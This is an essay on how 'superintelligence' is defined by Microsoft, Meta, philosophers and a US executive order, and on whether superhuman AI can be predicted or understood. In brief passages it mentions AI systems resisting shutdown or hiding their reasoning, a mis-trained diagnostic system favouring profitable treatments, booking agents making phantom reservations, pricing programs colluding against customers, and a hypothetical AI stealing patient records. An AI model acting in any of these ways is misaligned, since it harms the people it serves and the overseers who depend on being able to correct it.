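In the essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, describes "humanist superintelligence" as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people and humanity". Such systems would work on particular problems, mostly within one field, and people would stay in control of them. Suleyman excludes any "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy", as well as AI meant to outperform all humans at all tasks.

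He gives three examples. The first is a cheap AI companion for anyone who wants one, which would help with learning and daily chores but also push back when that was in the user's interest. The second is AI that helps produce better batteries, new materials and perhaps fusion power. The third is "medical superintelligence", which would diagnose the full range of illnesses at expert level. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO had already solved 85% of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20% at most.

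Under most definitions, a system that excels only at medicine is a narrow superhuman system, not a superintelligence. It seems that a "humanist superintelligence" need not be a superintelligence in this usual sense, because the term adds a condition about service but drops the requirement to excel at virtually everything. The companion is an exception, since helping with whatever a person is doing takes broad ability.

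On Microsoft AI's website, Suleyman gives a shorter definition: "advanced AI designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". This definition doesn't compare the AI with people, and it depends on what the designers intended, whereas the essay's depends on what the system does. If Microsoft built a system to help patients, but a training mistake led it to recommend whichever treatments earned hospitals the most, the system would meet the website's definition but not the essay's.

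Microsoft has kept using the idea. In September 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, insisted that any pursuit of superintelligence must "help humanity" and remain under human control (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). That month Microsoft AI also released a 37-page draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft forbids models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

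### Personal superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had announced a different goal in July 2025 in a short open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He looks forward to everyone having "a personal superintelligence that helps you achieve your goals", create things, have adventures and be a better friend. It would have to know its user deeply, perhaps through glasses that see and hear what the user does. Zuckerberg contrasts this with a plan he attributes to others in the industry, in which a central superintelligence automates all valuable work and humanity lives "on a dole of its output".

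The letter never defines "superintelligence". The magazine UnHerd took the whole phrase to mean technology more intelligent than a human "but also serving humans".

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in August 2026 with a much longer letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. His examples include a tutor with a PhD in every subject and an agent that works around the clock on its user's health, career and finances. His own agent monitors his sleep. When he bakes with his daughter, it plans recipes and orders the ingredients. These examples describe a very good assistant, but only the tutor would have to outperform every human.

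The companies also differ on whom the AI should serve. Microsoft's serves "humanity", while Meta's serves its user, within legal and safety limits. If a landlord and a tenant are in dispute, each could use a personal superintelligence against the other. It is much harder to say what a humanist superintelligence should do, because helping one is likely to hurt the other.

### Identical abilities, opposite aims

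The main objection to including service in the definition is that a system's abilities are separate from its aims. Suppose two copies of the same program outperform the best experts at virtually everything. A hospital uses one copy to find and repair weaknesses in its computers, while a gang uses the other to find the same weaknesses and steal patients' records.

| Definition | Does Guard qualify? | Does Thief qualify? |
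|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Yes | Yes |
| Suleyman's essay | Yes, if people can control it | No |
| Microsoft AI's website | Yes, if its designers meant it to serve people | The same as Guard, since they have the same designers |
| Meta's 2025 phrase, taken alone | Yes, for the hospital | Yes, for the gang |

If "superintelligence" by itself meant a system that serves people, Thief would not be one, even though it would score the same as Guard on every test of ability, and the hospital would need another word for the system attacking it. If the gang then stole Guard and gave it new instructions, Guard would stop being superintelligent without becoming worse at anything. Suleyman's wording also includes "always", so nobody could be certain that a system qualified until it had finished its last task.

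Bostrom gave the general form of this objection in 2012. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, and "final goal" to mean something an agent wants for its own sake. "More or less" allows for exceptions, such as a program too simple to represent a complicated goal. The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that a superintelligence would probably be harmful.

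A definition of superintelligence should not require service to people just because some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise what is right and want to do it. If they are right, and doing right includes serving people, the requirement is unnecessary. Otherwise, it excludes some of the most capable machines, which are the ones people would most need to discuss.

Neither company has made serving people part of the meaning of "superintelligence" on its own. Suleyman describes superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks, and admits that no one has given him a reassuring account of how to keep such a system safe. In 2025, Meta said it was "an open question" what people will direct superintelligence towards. The objection therefore applies only to someone who drops "humanist" or "personal" and still assumes that superintelligence will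 serve people.

### A goal for research

Both terms make more sense as statements of what a company wants to build. Suleyman wrote that he chose his term to show that Microsoft was not pursuing "some directionless technological goal". Engineers often name things by their purpose, as with the lifeboat, whose designers know to worry more about capsizing than about speed because it is meant to save people.

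A named goal can direct research in the same way. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft was prepared to give up some capability to keep people in control. A team that took this priority seriously would choose a diagnostic system with limited autonomy over a more capable one that nobody could stop.

But researchers also need to know whether they are getting closer to the goal. They can count correct diagnoses, while "in service of humanity" has no obvious unit of measurement, so the team may make most of its progress on the half of the goal it can measure. The draft code helps a little, because testers can check whether a model resists shutdown, though Thief might pass that test too if it stopped whenever the gang told it to.

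Readers have also questioned the essay's motive and goal. The person who posted *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* to the forum LessWrong expected accusations of "safety washing" but thought it was an honest attempt. A reader there objected to Suleyman's claim that humans matter more than AI, fearing it would lead him to deny that people could ever wrong a digital mind. A definition based on performance can leave open whether people can wrong a digital mind, but one that requires AI to be subordinate is harder to separate from that question.

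### Persuasive definitions

In 1938, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described persuasive definitions, which give a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keep its emotional force. Speakers use them, consciously or not, to change people's attitudes. In Stevenson's example, a community admires "cultured" people, meaning those who are widely read and know the arts. Someone who cares more about imagination then says that "culture" truly means imaginative sensitivity. If the others accept this, they will start to admire imaginatively sensitive people instead.

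"Humanist superintelligence" fits this description only partly. Readers can see from the adjective that Suleyman means something other than plain superintelligence, so he isn't quietly redefining the old word. "Medical superintelligence" is a better example, because it keeps the prestige of the word "superintelligence" even though the system needs to excel in only one field. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, describe Microsoft as the latest company to rebrand its AI work with that word.

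Meta's 2026 letter contains the clearest example of a definition that requires AI to serve people, though the word it defines this way is "alignment" rather than "superintelligence". AI researchers disagree about exactly what "alignment" means, but Suleyman's definition, making a system "care" enough about humans not to harm them, is typical. Meta instead defines it as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours". Zuckerberg then argues that billions of people will adopt personal agents only if they trust them, so by the time they do, Meta will "by definition" have solved alignment with people's interests.

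This doesn't follow even from his own definition. Widespread use shows that people want a product, not that it serves their interests. Billions of people have smoked cigarettes, and many investors have trusted swindlers for years. The new meaning also leaves out everyone except the user. An agent that helped a fraudster cheat pensioners would be helping its user achieve his goals, and only the letter's separate mention of legal and safety boundaries would rule it out.

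A persuasive definition is not necessarily a bad one. Zuckerberg has a real reason for his, which is that people's values conflict and no single system could satisfy them all. But he still has to argue for that view, and a reassuring word can make readers less likely to ask for his arguments.

### Can one system be cooperative?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that cooperation is "not an additional capability" but something that arises between agents as they respond to one another. They therefore reject listing cooperation as an ability, alongside chemistry and law, as a way to bring service into the definition without mentioning aims.

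They call a superintelligence "solipsistic" if its developers treat the world as if it doesn't react to the system. Most AI training treats the world this way, since a set of test questions stays the same however well a model answers them. In their opening example, set on a Friday evening in 2027, competing AI booking services make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't eat out although there are empty tables.

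Suppose 200 groups want 100 restaurant tables. When tested on last year's records, a booking program gets its user a table 90% of the time. If all 200 groups use it, at most 50% can get a table. If the programs also hold spare bookings and cancel them so late that 20 tables stay empty, at most 40% can. The program would still score 90% on its developers' test, but its widespread use has changed the task.

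Trivedi and colleagues express this as

P_π(s′ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ | s, a)

where P is the probability that situation s′ will follow if the program takes action a in situation s, and π is the program's whole way of behaving. The left-hand side is the probability after people and other programs have adapted to π. The right-hand side is the one the developers assumed.

Whether the programs cooperate can also depend on something outside them. If a table is worth $40 to a group, and a spare booking raises its chance of getting one by 10 percentage points, the spare is worth $4. Every program will make a spare booking if it costs nothing, but none will if restaurants charge $5 for each unused booking. Programs with the same abilities and aims would therefore waste tables in a town without the fee but not in a town with it. A program could still be better or worse at cooperative skills, such as keeping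 promises or proposing such a fee, but these skills don't guarantee a cooperative result.

Trivedi and colleagues reject the objection that a superintelligence could predict how everyone would adapt. They argue that the situation would be new, that people change their behaviour when they know a machine is predicting it, and that there are too many combinations of people, institutions and programs to model. These are good reasons to expect mistakes, though a more capable system would presumably make fewer. Trivedi and colleagues add that even a perfect prediction wouldn't give people a say in decisions that affect them. That seems right, but it is a point about legitimacy, which no increase in ability could address.

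Their argument is a problem for both companies. A system can follow its instructions perfectly and still contribute to a harmful result, so testing each humanist system separately would not show that together they served humanity. Zuckerberg expects competition to restrain personal superintelligences. In his example, one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. Replying to a similar argument, Trivedi and colleagues say that competition produces cooperation only under certain conditions, such as repeated dealings between identifiable partners who can punish cheating. A court is an unusually favourable example because it has a judge, strict rules and named parties. In markets, however, pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, which benefited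 sellers at their customers' expense.

Genewein and colleagues answer that a sufficiently general measure of intelligence already includes cooperation. The Legg-Hutter score covers all computable tasks, including cooperative ones and ones in which the world keeps changing, so in principle maximising it doesn't produce a solipsistic superintelligence. They accept that avoiding one in practice is an important problem, and that solving it will take more than high scores on a vast number of mostly static tests. The two papers take similar positions, and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind co-wrote both.

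The answer is right about which tasks the score includes, but the score gives almost no weight to complex ones, such as a town full of diners, restaurants and rival programs. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that adding more tasks won't close the gap unless the test accounts for how others adapt to the system being tested. They propose tests in which the other participants learn and change their strategies in response to the system.

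Even a test of that kind would measure how much reward the system obtained. A high scorer will cooperate or deceive, depending on which brings more reward. Guard and Thief would still get the same score, since a good con artist understands trust at least as well as an honest negotiator does.

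## Why abilities above the human level are hard to imagine

People can picture an AGI by thinking of a competent colleague, but they have no comparable example for an ASI. In *A Possible Path to ASI*, Miessler says that ASI is the more intuitive term, since "super" just means above human, but that it is harder to think about because we have never seen anything smarter than us. The closest examples are programs that beat everyone at one game, such as chess or Go.

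Abilities above the human level can be hard to imagine because we may be unable to predict what a system would do, understand what it has produced, or recognise that its work is beyond any human. These difficulties can occur separately. A chess program's next move is hard to predict, but its strength is easy to recognise after it has won fifty games in a row. The forecast "this bridge will fail in March" is easy to understand, but until March nobody can tell whether it is better than an engineer's guess.

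### Predicting what it would do

Vinge learned about the problem of prediction as a young writer. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee with artificially enhanced intelligence, and the sequel he most wanted to write was about the first enhanced human. He never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account of this. A human author can describe a chimpanzee that becomes as clever as a person, but to describe the ideas of someone far cleverer than any person, the author would have to think of those ideas first. By 1993 Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

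A much weaker chess player likewise can't predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could would play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that this limit applies only to people working without a machine's help, since anyone with a copy of the program can run it to see its moves.

The limit also depends on the kind of work. A football fan might predict exactly where a striker will place a penalty without being able to kick the ball there. But most cognitive work produces words, numbers or designs, and predicting those in full is the same as producing them. Someone who could predict every sentence of a superhuman legal brief could write the brief.

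We can still predict some things about a system more capable than we are. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being less sure of a system's next action and more sure of the eventual result. A beginner who plays Deep Blue has little idea where it will move, but can be almost certain of losing.

This may seem odd, because the result of a game depends on nothing but the moves. Arbital explains it with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue then picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your expectations about its next move are exactly the same as for Deep Blue, but your expectations about the game should be very different. Suppose that on each turn you unknowingly give a total probability of 10% to moves that would lose the game.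 Over 40 turns, RandomBlue's chance of avoiding all of them is only

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015

or 1.5%. Deep Blue can see that the moves are bad and avoids them.

If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, so your prospects are worse than you thought, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably just a blunder.

To predict the result, though, you have to know what the system is trying to achieve and that it is better than its opponents at achieving it. In chess, both are fairly clear. Even in games the prediction can fail, as it did when the Go program KataGo lost to an amateur who knew how to exploit its blind spot. Outside games, a system's aim may be unknown. According to Arbital, we could still recognise some of the means it uses. If explorers found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could infer that it carried electrical power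 efficiently, but not whether it belonged to a hospital or a weapon.

The principle also gives no way to predict when a system will become strong enough for it to apply. Mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so the goal was well known. But Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that a week before an AI-assisted proof appeared in November 2026, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

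### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Some kinds of superintelligence are much easier to picture than others. In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes three. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

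Speed is the easiest superhuman ability to imagine because we can calculate its effects. A year has 8,760 hours, so a mind that ran 1,000 times faster than ours would live through a year in 8.76 hours, about one working day. It would complete a forty-year career in about two weeks.

The rest of the world would seem extremely slow to it. If a human colleague took an hour to answer a question, the wait would feel like six weeks. Genewein and colleagues list "real time" among the limits on any ASI, because experiments on things too complicated to simulate accurately, such as living organisms, take as long as they take. Suppose that 90% of the time needed to develop a drug goes on thinking and 10% on waiting for experiments. Making the thinking 1,000 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of

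1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 9.9

so ten years of work would take about one. Making the thinking a million times faster would hardly help further, because the waiting alone takes a year.

A collective superintelligence is also fairly easy to picture, since we know what large organisations do. The main difference is how software can share what it learns. If 1,000 trainee doctors each see 1,000 patients, each trainee has the experience of 1,000 patients, plus whatever the others find time to describe. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical copies of an AI can share both records of their experiences and the changes that learning makes to each copy. In principle, each of 1,000 copies could learn from all one million patients.

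Quality superintelligence is the kind that is hard to imagine. Vinge's example of a dog's mind running at high speed is meant to show that speed can't substitute for quality. But it only shows that dogs and people differ in the quality of their intelligence. Whether people and machines could differ in a similar way is disputed.

### Could there be ideas that no human can grasp?

The usual argument that some ideas could be beyond human understanding starts by comparing us with chimpanzees. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor six or seven million years ago. Our brains are about three times as large as theirs but have much the same layout. No chimpanzee understands what a prime number is, and it seems unlikely that more time or more chimpanzees would help. If a fairly modest change to the brain made so much difference, a further change might give a machine ideas that we could never follow,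 however well it explained them.

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave this possibility a precise form in 1989. A type of mind is "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats can't, and humans things that monkeys can't. McGinn saw no reason for this series to end with humans, and he thought that how the brain produces consciousness is closed to us. We observe experiences by introspection and neurons by examining the brain, but neither method shows us both. He concluded that neither could lead us to whatever connects them, although a different kind of mind might find the connection simple.

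The physicist David Deutsch rejects the whole idea. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that can be explained at all. His reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory.
2. A human brain, with the help of pen and paper, is a universal computer.
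3. Understanding an explanation is a kind of computation.
4. So people can understand anything that any other mind can, and a machine could surpass them only in speed and memory.

People can also add to their own speed and memory by using computers, so on Deutsch's view even those advantages need not be permanent.

Deutsch also responds to the argument from apes. He regards the change from ape to human as a jump to universality, like the one from tally marks or Roman numerals to modern digits. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, while ten digits are enough to write any whole number. A better system might be quicker to use, but it couldn't express any whole number that digits can't. If human thought is universal in the same way, there is no further level for a machine to reach.

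The third step is the weakest, because running a program evidently isn't enough to understand what it does. Suppose an AI performs 10¹⁵ simple operations to answer a question. A person doing the same operations by hand, at one a second, would take about 30 million years to get the answer and still have no idea why it was right.

Deutsch could reply that nobody understands anything in this way. A student learns calculus from a short explanation, without retracing everything that happened in Newton's brain. We break long arguments into parts, name the parts and think with the names. This reply works when a short explanation exists. But some facts might be true only for very long and untidy reasons, so any summary leaves out something essential. A mind that could consider a million details at once might find such a fact obvious, while people could only check the details one at a time.

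Deutsch would call this a difference in memory, but a large enough difference in memory might have all the effects that Bostrom expects from a difference in quality. Much of the dispute would then be about terminology, because on either view the machine would have insights that no living person could share.

McGinn's side has a different problem. It can't offer a clear example, because anyone who could describe an ungraspable idea in detail would already have partly grasped it. Consciousness may just be an unsolved problem. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn what the stars are made of, but within thirty years scientists were working it out from starlight. Comte was wrong about the available methods rather than about human concepts, but people who are stuck on a problem can't easily tell which of the two they lack.

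The comparison with apes also involves more than a difference in brains. People who lived 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no algebra, so a large part of the distance between a chimpanzee and a mathematician comes from knowledge accumulated over generations. That makes the human advantage look partly like collective superintelligence. Accumulated knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though, since chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn algebra either.

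The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people take in and pass on information very slowly compared with how much their brains process, which forces us to rely on simplified ideas such as "inflation" or "checkmate". A machine that can take in several books in seconds may not need such simplifications, or may form quite different ones. It might then reach correct conclusions without anything we would call an explanation. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human concepts to some degree, but they don't know whether this is enough.

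### What a chess program can teach a grandmaster

Researchers can look for concepts of this kind in chess programs, which are already far above the human level. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 study, found many human concepts in the neural network of a program that had learned entirely by playing against itself, without any human games. This suggests that at least some of our chess concepts reflect the game itself and not just human habits.

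In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found less agreement in a different program, which plays at grandmaster level. The program is a neural network, which processes a position in a series of layers. From the early layers, they could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute most to the program's strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%. Guessing would achieve 50% for a concept present in half of all positions. So the program seems to start with something like our description of the board and then replace it with a different one. Whether people could learn that second description is hard to say, because failing to find our concepts in a layer doesn't reveal what is there instead.

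The most direct test is to teach a program's concepts to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts missing from human games and found positions that illustrated each one. Four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices in others, and finally attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved, although by very different amounts, and one failed to learn one of the concepts.

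The result supports Deutsch to some extent, since the grandmasters learned something from a superhuman player that no human had taught them. But the study had only four participants, and some of their improvement may have come from practising on unusual positions. A comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles would have helped to separate the two effects. More importantly, Schut and colleagues deliberately selected teachable concepts, keeping one only if another program could learn it from examples. If AlphaZero also has concepts that no one can teach, this method would have discarded them before any grandmaster saw them. The study shows that people can learn some superhuman knowledge, but it couldn't have shown that they can learn all of it.

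### A proof that people can check but don't yet understand

In November 2026 mathematicians received a much larger piece of work to understand. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula gives an estimate of about 78,628, an error of 130. The hypothesis implies that as the limit of the count rises, the error never grows much faster than the limit's square root, which is 1,000 for a limit of one million.

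On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that allows a computer to check every step of an argument, and came with no readable version. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. The volunteers who checked it had confirmed four things:

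- The formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Lean's public library of mathematics, says what mathematicians mean by it.
- The code runs without errors.
- It proves exactly that statement, and not an altered version.
- Several independently written checking programs accept the proof.

A person can do all of this without understanding the argument, just as an auditor can confirm every sum in a company's accounts without learning why its profits fell.

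Understanding has come much more slowly. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had "digested" them and put this one last. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. At ten minutes a page and eight hours a day, reading it would take five working years. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the November 22 version still depends on thirteen statements the guide doesn't prove.

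But much of the difficulty seems to come from poor presentation. On November 25 Luke Sernau, other colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. An edition meant for reading has 300,000 lines. The first version must have contained an enormous amount of material that the argument didn't need, as Alpöge suspected. Tao's early impression was that the proof relies on modern number theory, which is difficult but already known to specialists. So far, nothing about the proof suggests that it contains an idea that humans can't understand. It looks more like the work of a system with great speed and a very large memory, the only kind of superiority Deutsch allows.

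Even so, mathematicians might come to depend on machines to explain what machines have found, and the explanations could be wrong. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a study of an earlier AI result, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which found that the written proof and the Lean proof did not correspond. A mathematician could therefore spend months on the written version and learn a different argument from the one the computer had checked.

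A lack of understanding matters more in mathematics than in chess. A chess player who copies a program's move wins whether or not she knows why it is good, but a mathematician who has only a certificate that a theorem is true can't adapt the method to the next problem. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for their real goal, human understanding. He proposes giving explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had. This assumes that people will be able to follow the explanations, which seems reasonable for the proofs produced so far.

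### Would people "just instantly know"?

In his June 2026 definitions, Miessler expects the output of superintelligence to feel alien and completely original, and writes that "you'll just instantly know a human could not have done it". By contrast, he says existing AI impresses people mostly by its speed.

The best-known example of an alien-looking idea is AlphaGo's move 37, from the second game of its March 2016 match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, where professionals would have expected it to give away too much territory. One commentator called the move very strange, and another thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game and later the match, four games to one.

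Miessler could point to the reaction to move 37 of Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the year before. After initial confusion, Fan said that it was not a human move and called it beautiful. AlphaGo had estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times. But it is easier to see that a move is unlike human play than to see that it is better. A terrible move would also have looked strange, and experts agreed that move 37 was strange well before they agreed that it was good.

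Lee matched it in the fourth game with move 78, which AlphaGo had also given a one-in-10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo responded badly and lost. A spectator who assumed that the most astonishing moves came from the machine would have been wrong about Lee's.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder test. People could tell immediately that no human had typed it, because a mathematician writing 100 lines of Lean a day would need 680 working years to produce 17 million lines. Within a week there was a version of 76,000 lines, which would take only about three years. The theorem was the same and the new version was surely better, but the obvious sign that a machine had written the proof had largely disappeared. People had recognised the quantity of work, which is close to the speed that Miessler warns us not to mistake for intelligence.

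On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Both proofs were too long for anyone to judge quickly, and people needed AI to work out which one to trust. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading Masullo's draft for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

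It is also hard to establish that a human "could not have done it". Nobody had proved the hypothesis in 167 years, but Fermat's Last Theorem was open for more than 350 before Andrew Wiles proved it without AI. Alpöge also guided Claude for months, so the proof isn't purely a machine's work.

Small advantages are harder still to recognise. Suppose the best doctor in the world diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and a machine diagnoses 92%. The machine meets Miessler's definition of ASI in this field, which requires it only to be better than any human expert. But a single diagnosis from the machine looks like any other diagnosis. For the difference to reach twice its standard error, a tester would need

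n = (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.01² ≈ 1,600

cases from each. Miessler could say that he has much larger advantages in mind, but then his test and his definition pick out different systems.

His test would work best for achievements that are hard to produce and easy to check. If a machine cured a disease that every laboratory had failed to cure, patients would recover whether or not anyone understood the treatment. The test would work worst for advice whose results take decades to appear, such as how to reform a pension system. The best advice might look ordinary or even foolish at first, as move 37 did, and nobody could rerun the country's history with a human adviser to compare the results.

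### Bounds from below and above

Genewein and colleagues try to reason about ASI without imagining it. They approach it from below, by extending current trends, and from above, by asking what no intelligence could do.

The main trend from below is the growth of computing power. They estimate that each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing for the same money, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms make each unit of computing go three times as far. Multiplied together, these give

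1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to a factor of 10 a year. If that continued for a decade, developers would have ten billion times as much effective computing power. For every copy of an AI system they can run today, they could run more copies than there are people on Earth.

Falling costs give a more cautious lower bound. If spending stopped growing and no system became more capable, the cost of running a given AI task would still fall by a factor of at least four a year. A task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Almost anyone could then afford feats that only the richest companies can attempt now, so the world would be unfamiliar even under this pessimistic projection.

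The rate at which more computing increases ability is unknown, though. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, a decade of growth adds ten steps. If ability rises in proportion to computing, the same decade multiplies it by ten billion. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between. They also warn that an ASI may be very different from an extrapolation of present systems.

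The upper limit of the paper's continuum of intelligence is AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run. The paper also lists more specific limits on any real system.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | Light takes 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, which would feel like over a minute to a mind 1,000 times faster than ours |
| Real time | A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years |
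| Physical manipulation | Building a power station takes materials, energy and time, however good the design |
| Ignorance | No one can forecast the weather precisely from imprecise measurements |
| Complexity | For some problems, the work needed grows far faster than any computer could |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop |

Lack of information may be the limit on an ASI that people most often overlook. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If an ASI had instruments 1,000 times as accurate as ours, its errors would take about ten more doublings to grow as large as ours, so it could forecast about 20 days further ahead. Another 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement, and greater intelligence would help only in building the instruments.

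The limits set by computational complexity are less strict than they appear. There are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible round trips through 30 cities, and a computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them every second would need 140,000 years to find the shortest by checking them all. Ordinary software finds it almost at once by ruling out most routes without trying them. Genewein and colleagues note that such limits often describe the worst case, and that good approximate answers can take far less computation.

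This leaves a very wide space between the two bounds. Genewein and colleagues admit that their list doesn't show whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain, since neither clearly breaks any of the limits. The existence of limits is also little reassurance. Arbital draws a comparison with a supernova, which has a finite temperature but is still far too hot for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone.

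## Superintelligence as defined in law and policy

A law on superintelligence has to specify which systems it covers, while researchers can leave the term's boundaries vague. In the United States, the term now has an official meaning that covers nearly every AI system in use. Campaigners and legislators who want to control superintelligence use the term for far more capable systems.

### Executive Order 14434

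On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026), agencies must also "not acknowledge" the older terms. The order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change statutes or require agencies to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants.

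The order defines "Super Intelligence" as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing statute, as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That statute covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by people.

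This definition doesn't require a system to outperform any comparison class by any margin. Even a spam filter that is wrong half the time qualifies, because people give it the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox, and it predicts which messages are junk and moves them to another folder.

The statute's next sentence could exclude a few very simple programs. According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, it describes AI systems as perceiving an environment, turning what they perceive into models by automated analysis, and using the models to formulate options. A spam filter that learns from millions of labelled messages does this. A filter that only blocks messages containing words on a fixed list makes decisions but builds no model, so it might not qualify. It is unclear whether the sentence sets an extra condition or just describes typical systems.

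The administration's main reason for the change is that the old name no longer fits AI. The order describes frontier systems as doing "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". A White House fact sheet adds that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since July 2025, when he called the technology "pure genius". He also asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

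The argument about frontier systems may justify renaming them, but the order gives the same name to spam filters. The complaint about "artificial" seems to rest on the sense of "fake", as in artificial flowers. The word can also mean "made by people", as in an artificial lake, which holds real water.

### A word that was already taken

Critics object that "superintelligence" already had a meaning. The standfirst of *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) calls it "an existing term of art". Representative Ted Lieu of California said Congress would use "SI" only for a large language model that had reached or was close to "the high bar of super intelligence". The day after Trump signed the order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

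The objection is strong because the order leaves federal officials without a plain word for the older idea. If Congress prohibited superintelligence and a court used the order's definition, the government would have to switch off its spam filters. The new usage can also make ordinary statements sound alarming. On November 13, when all flights in the United States had stopped, a reporter asked the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, whether an AI error might be responsible. Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here," and said he couldn't rule anything out. Someone who knew only the older meaning might have thought that a machine more intelligent than any human had stopped the flights.

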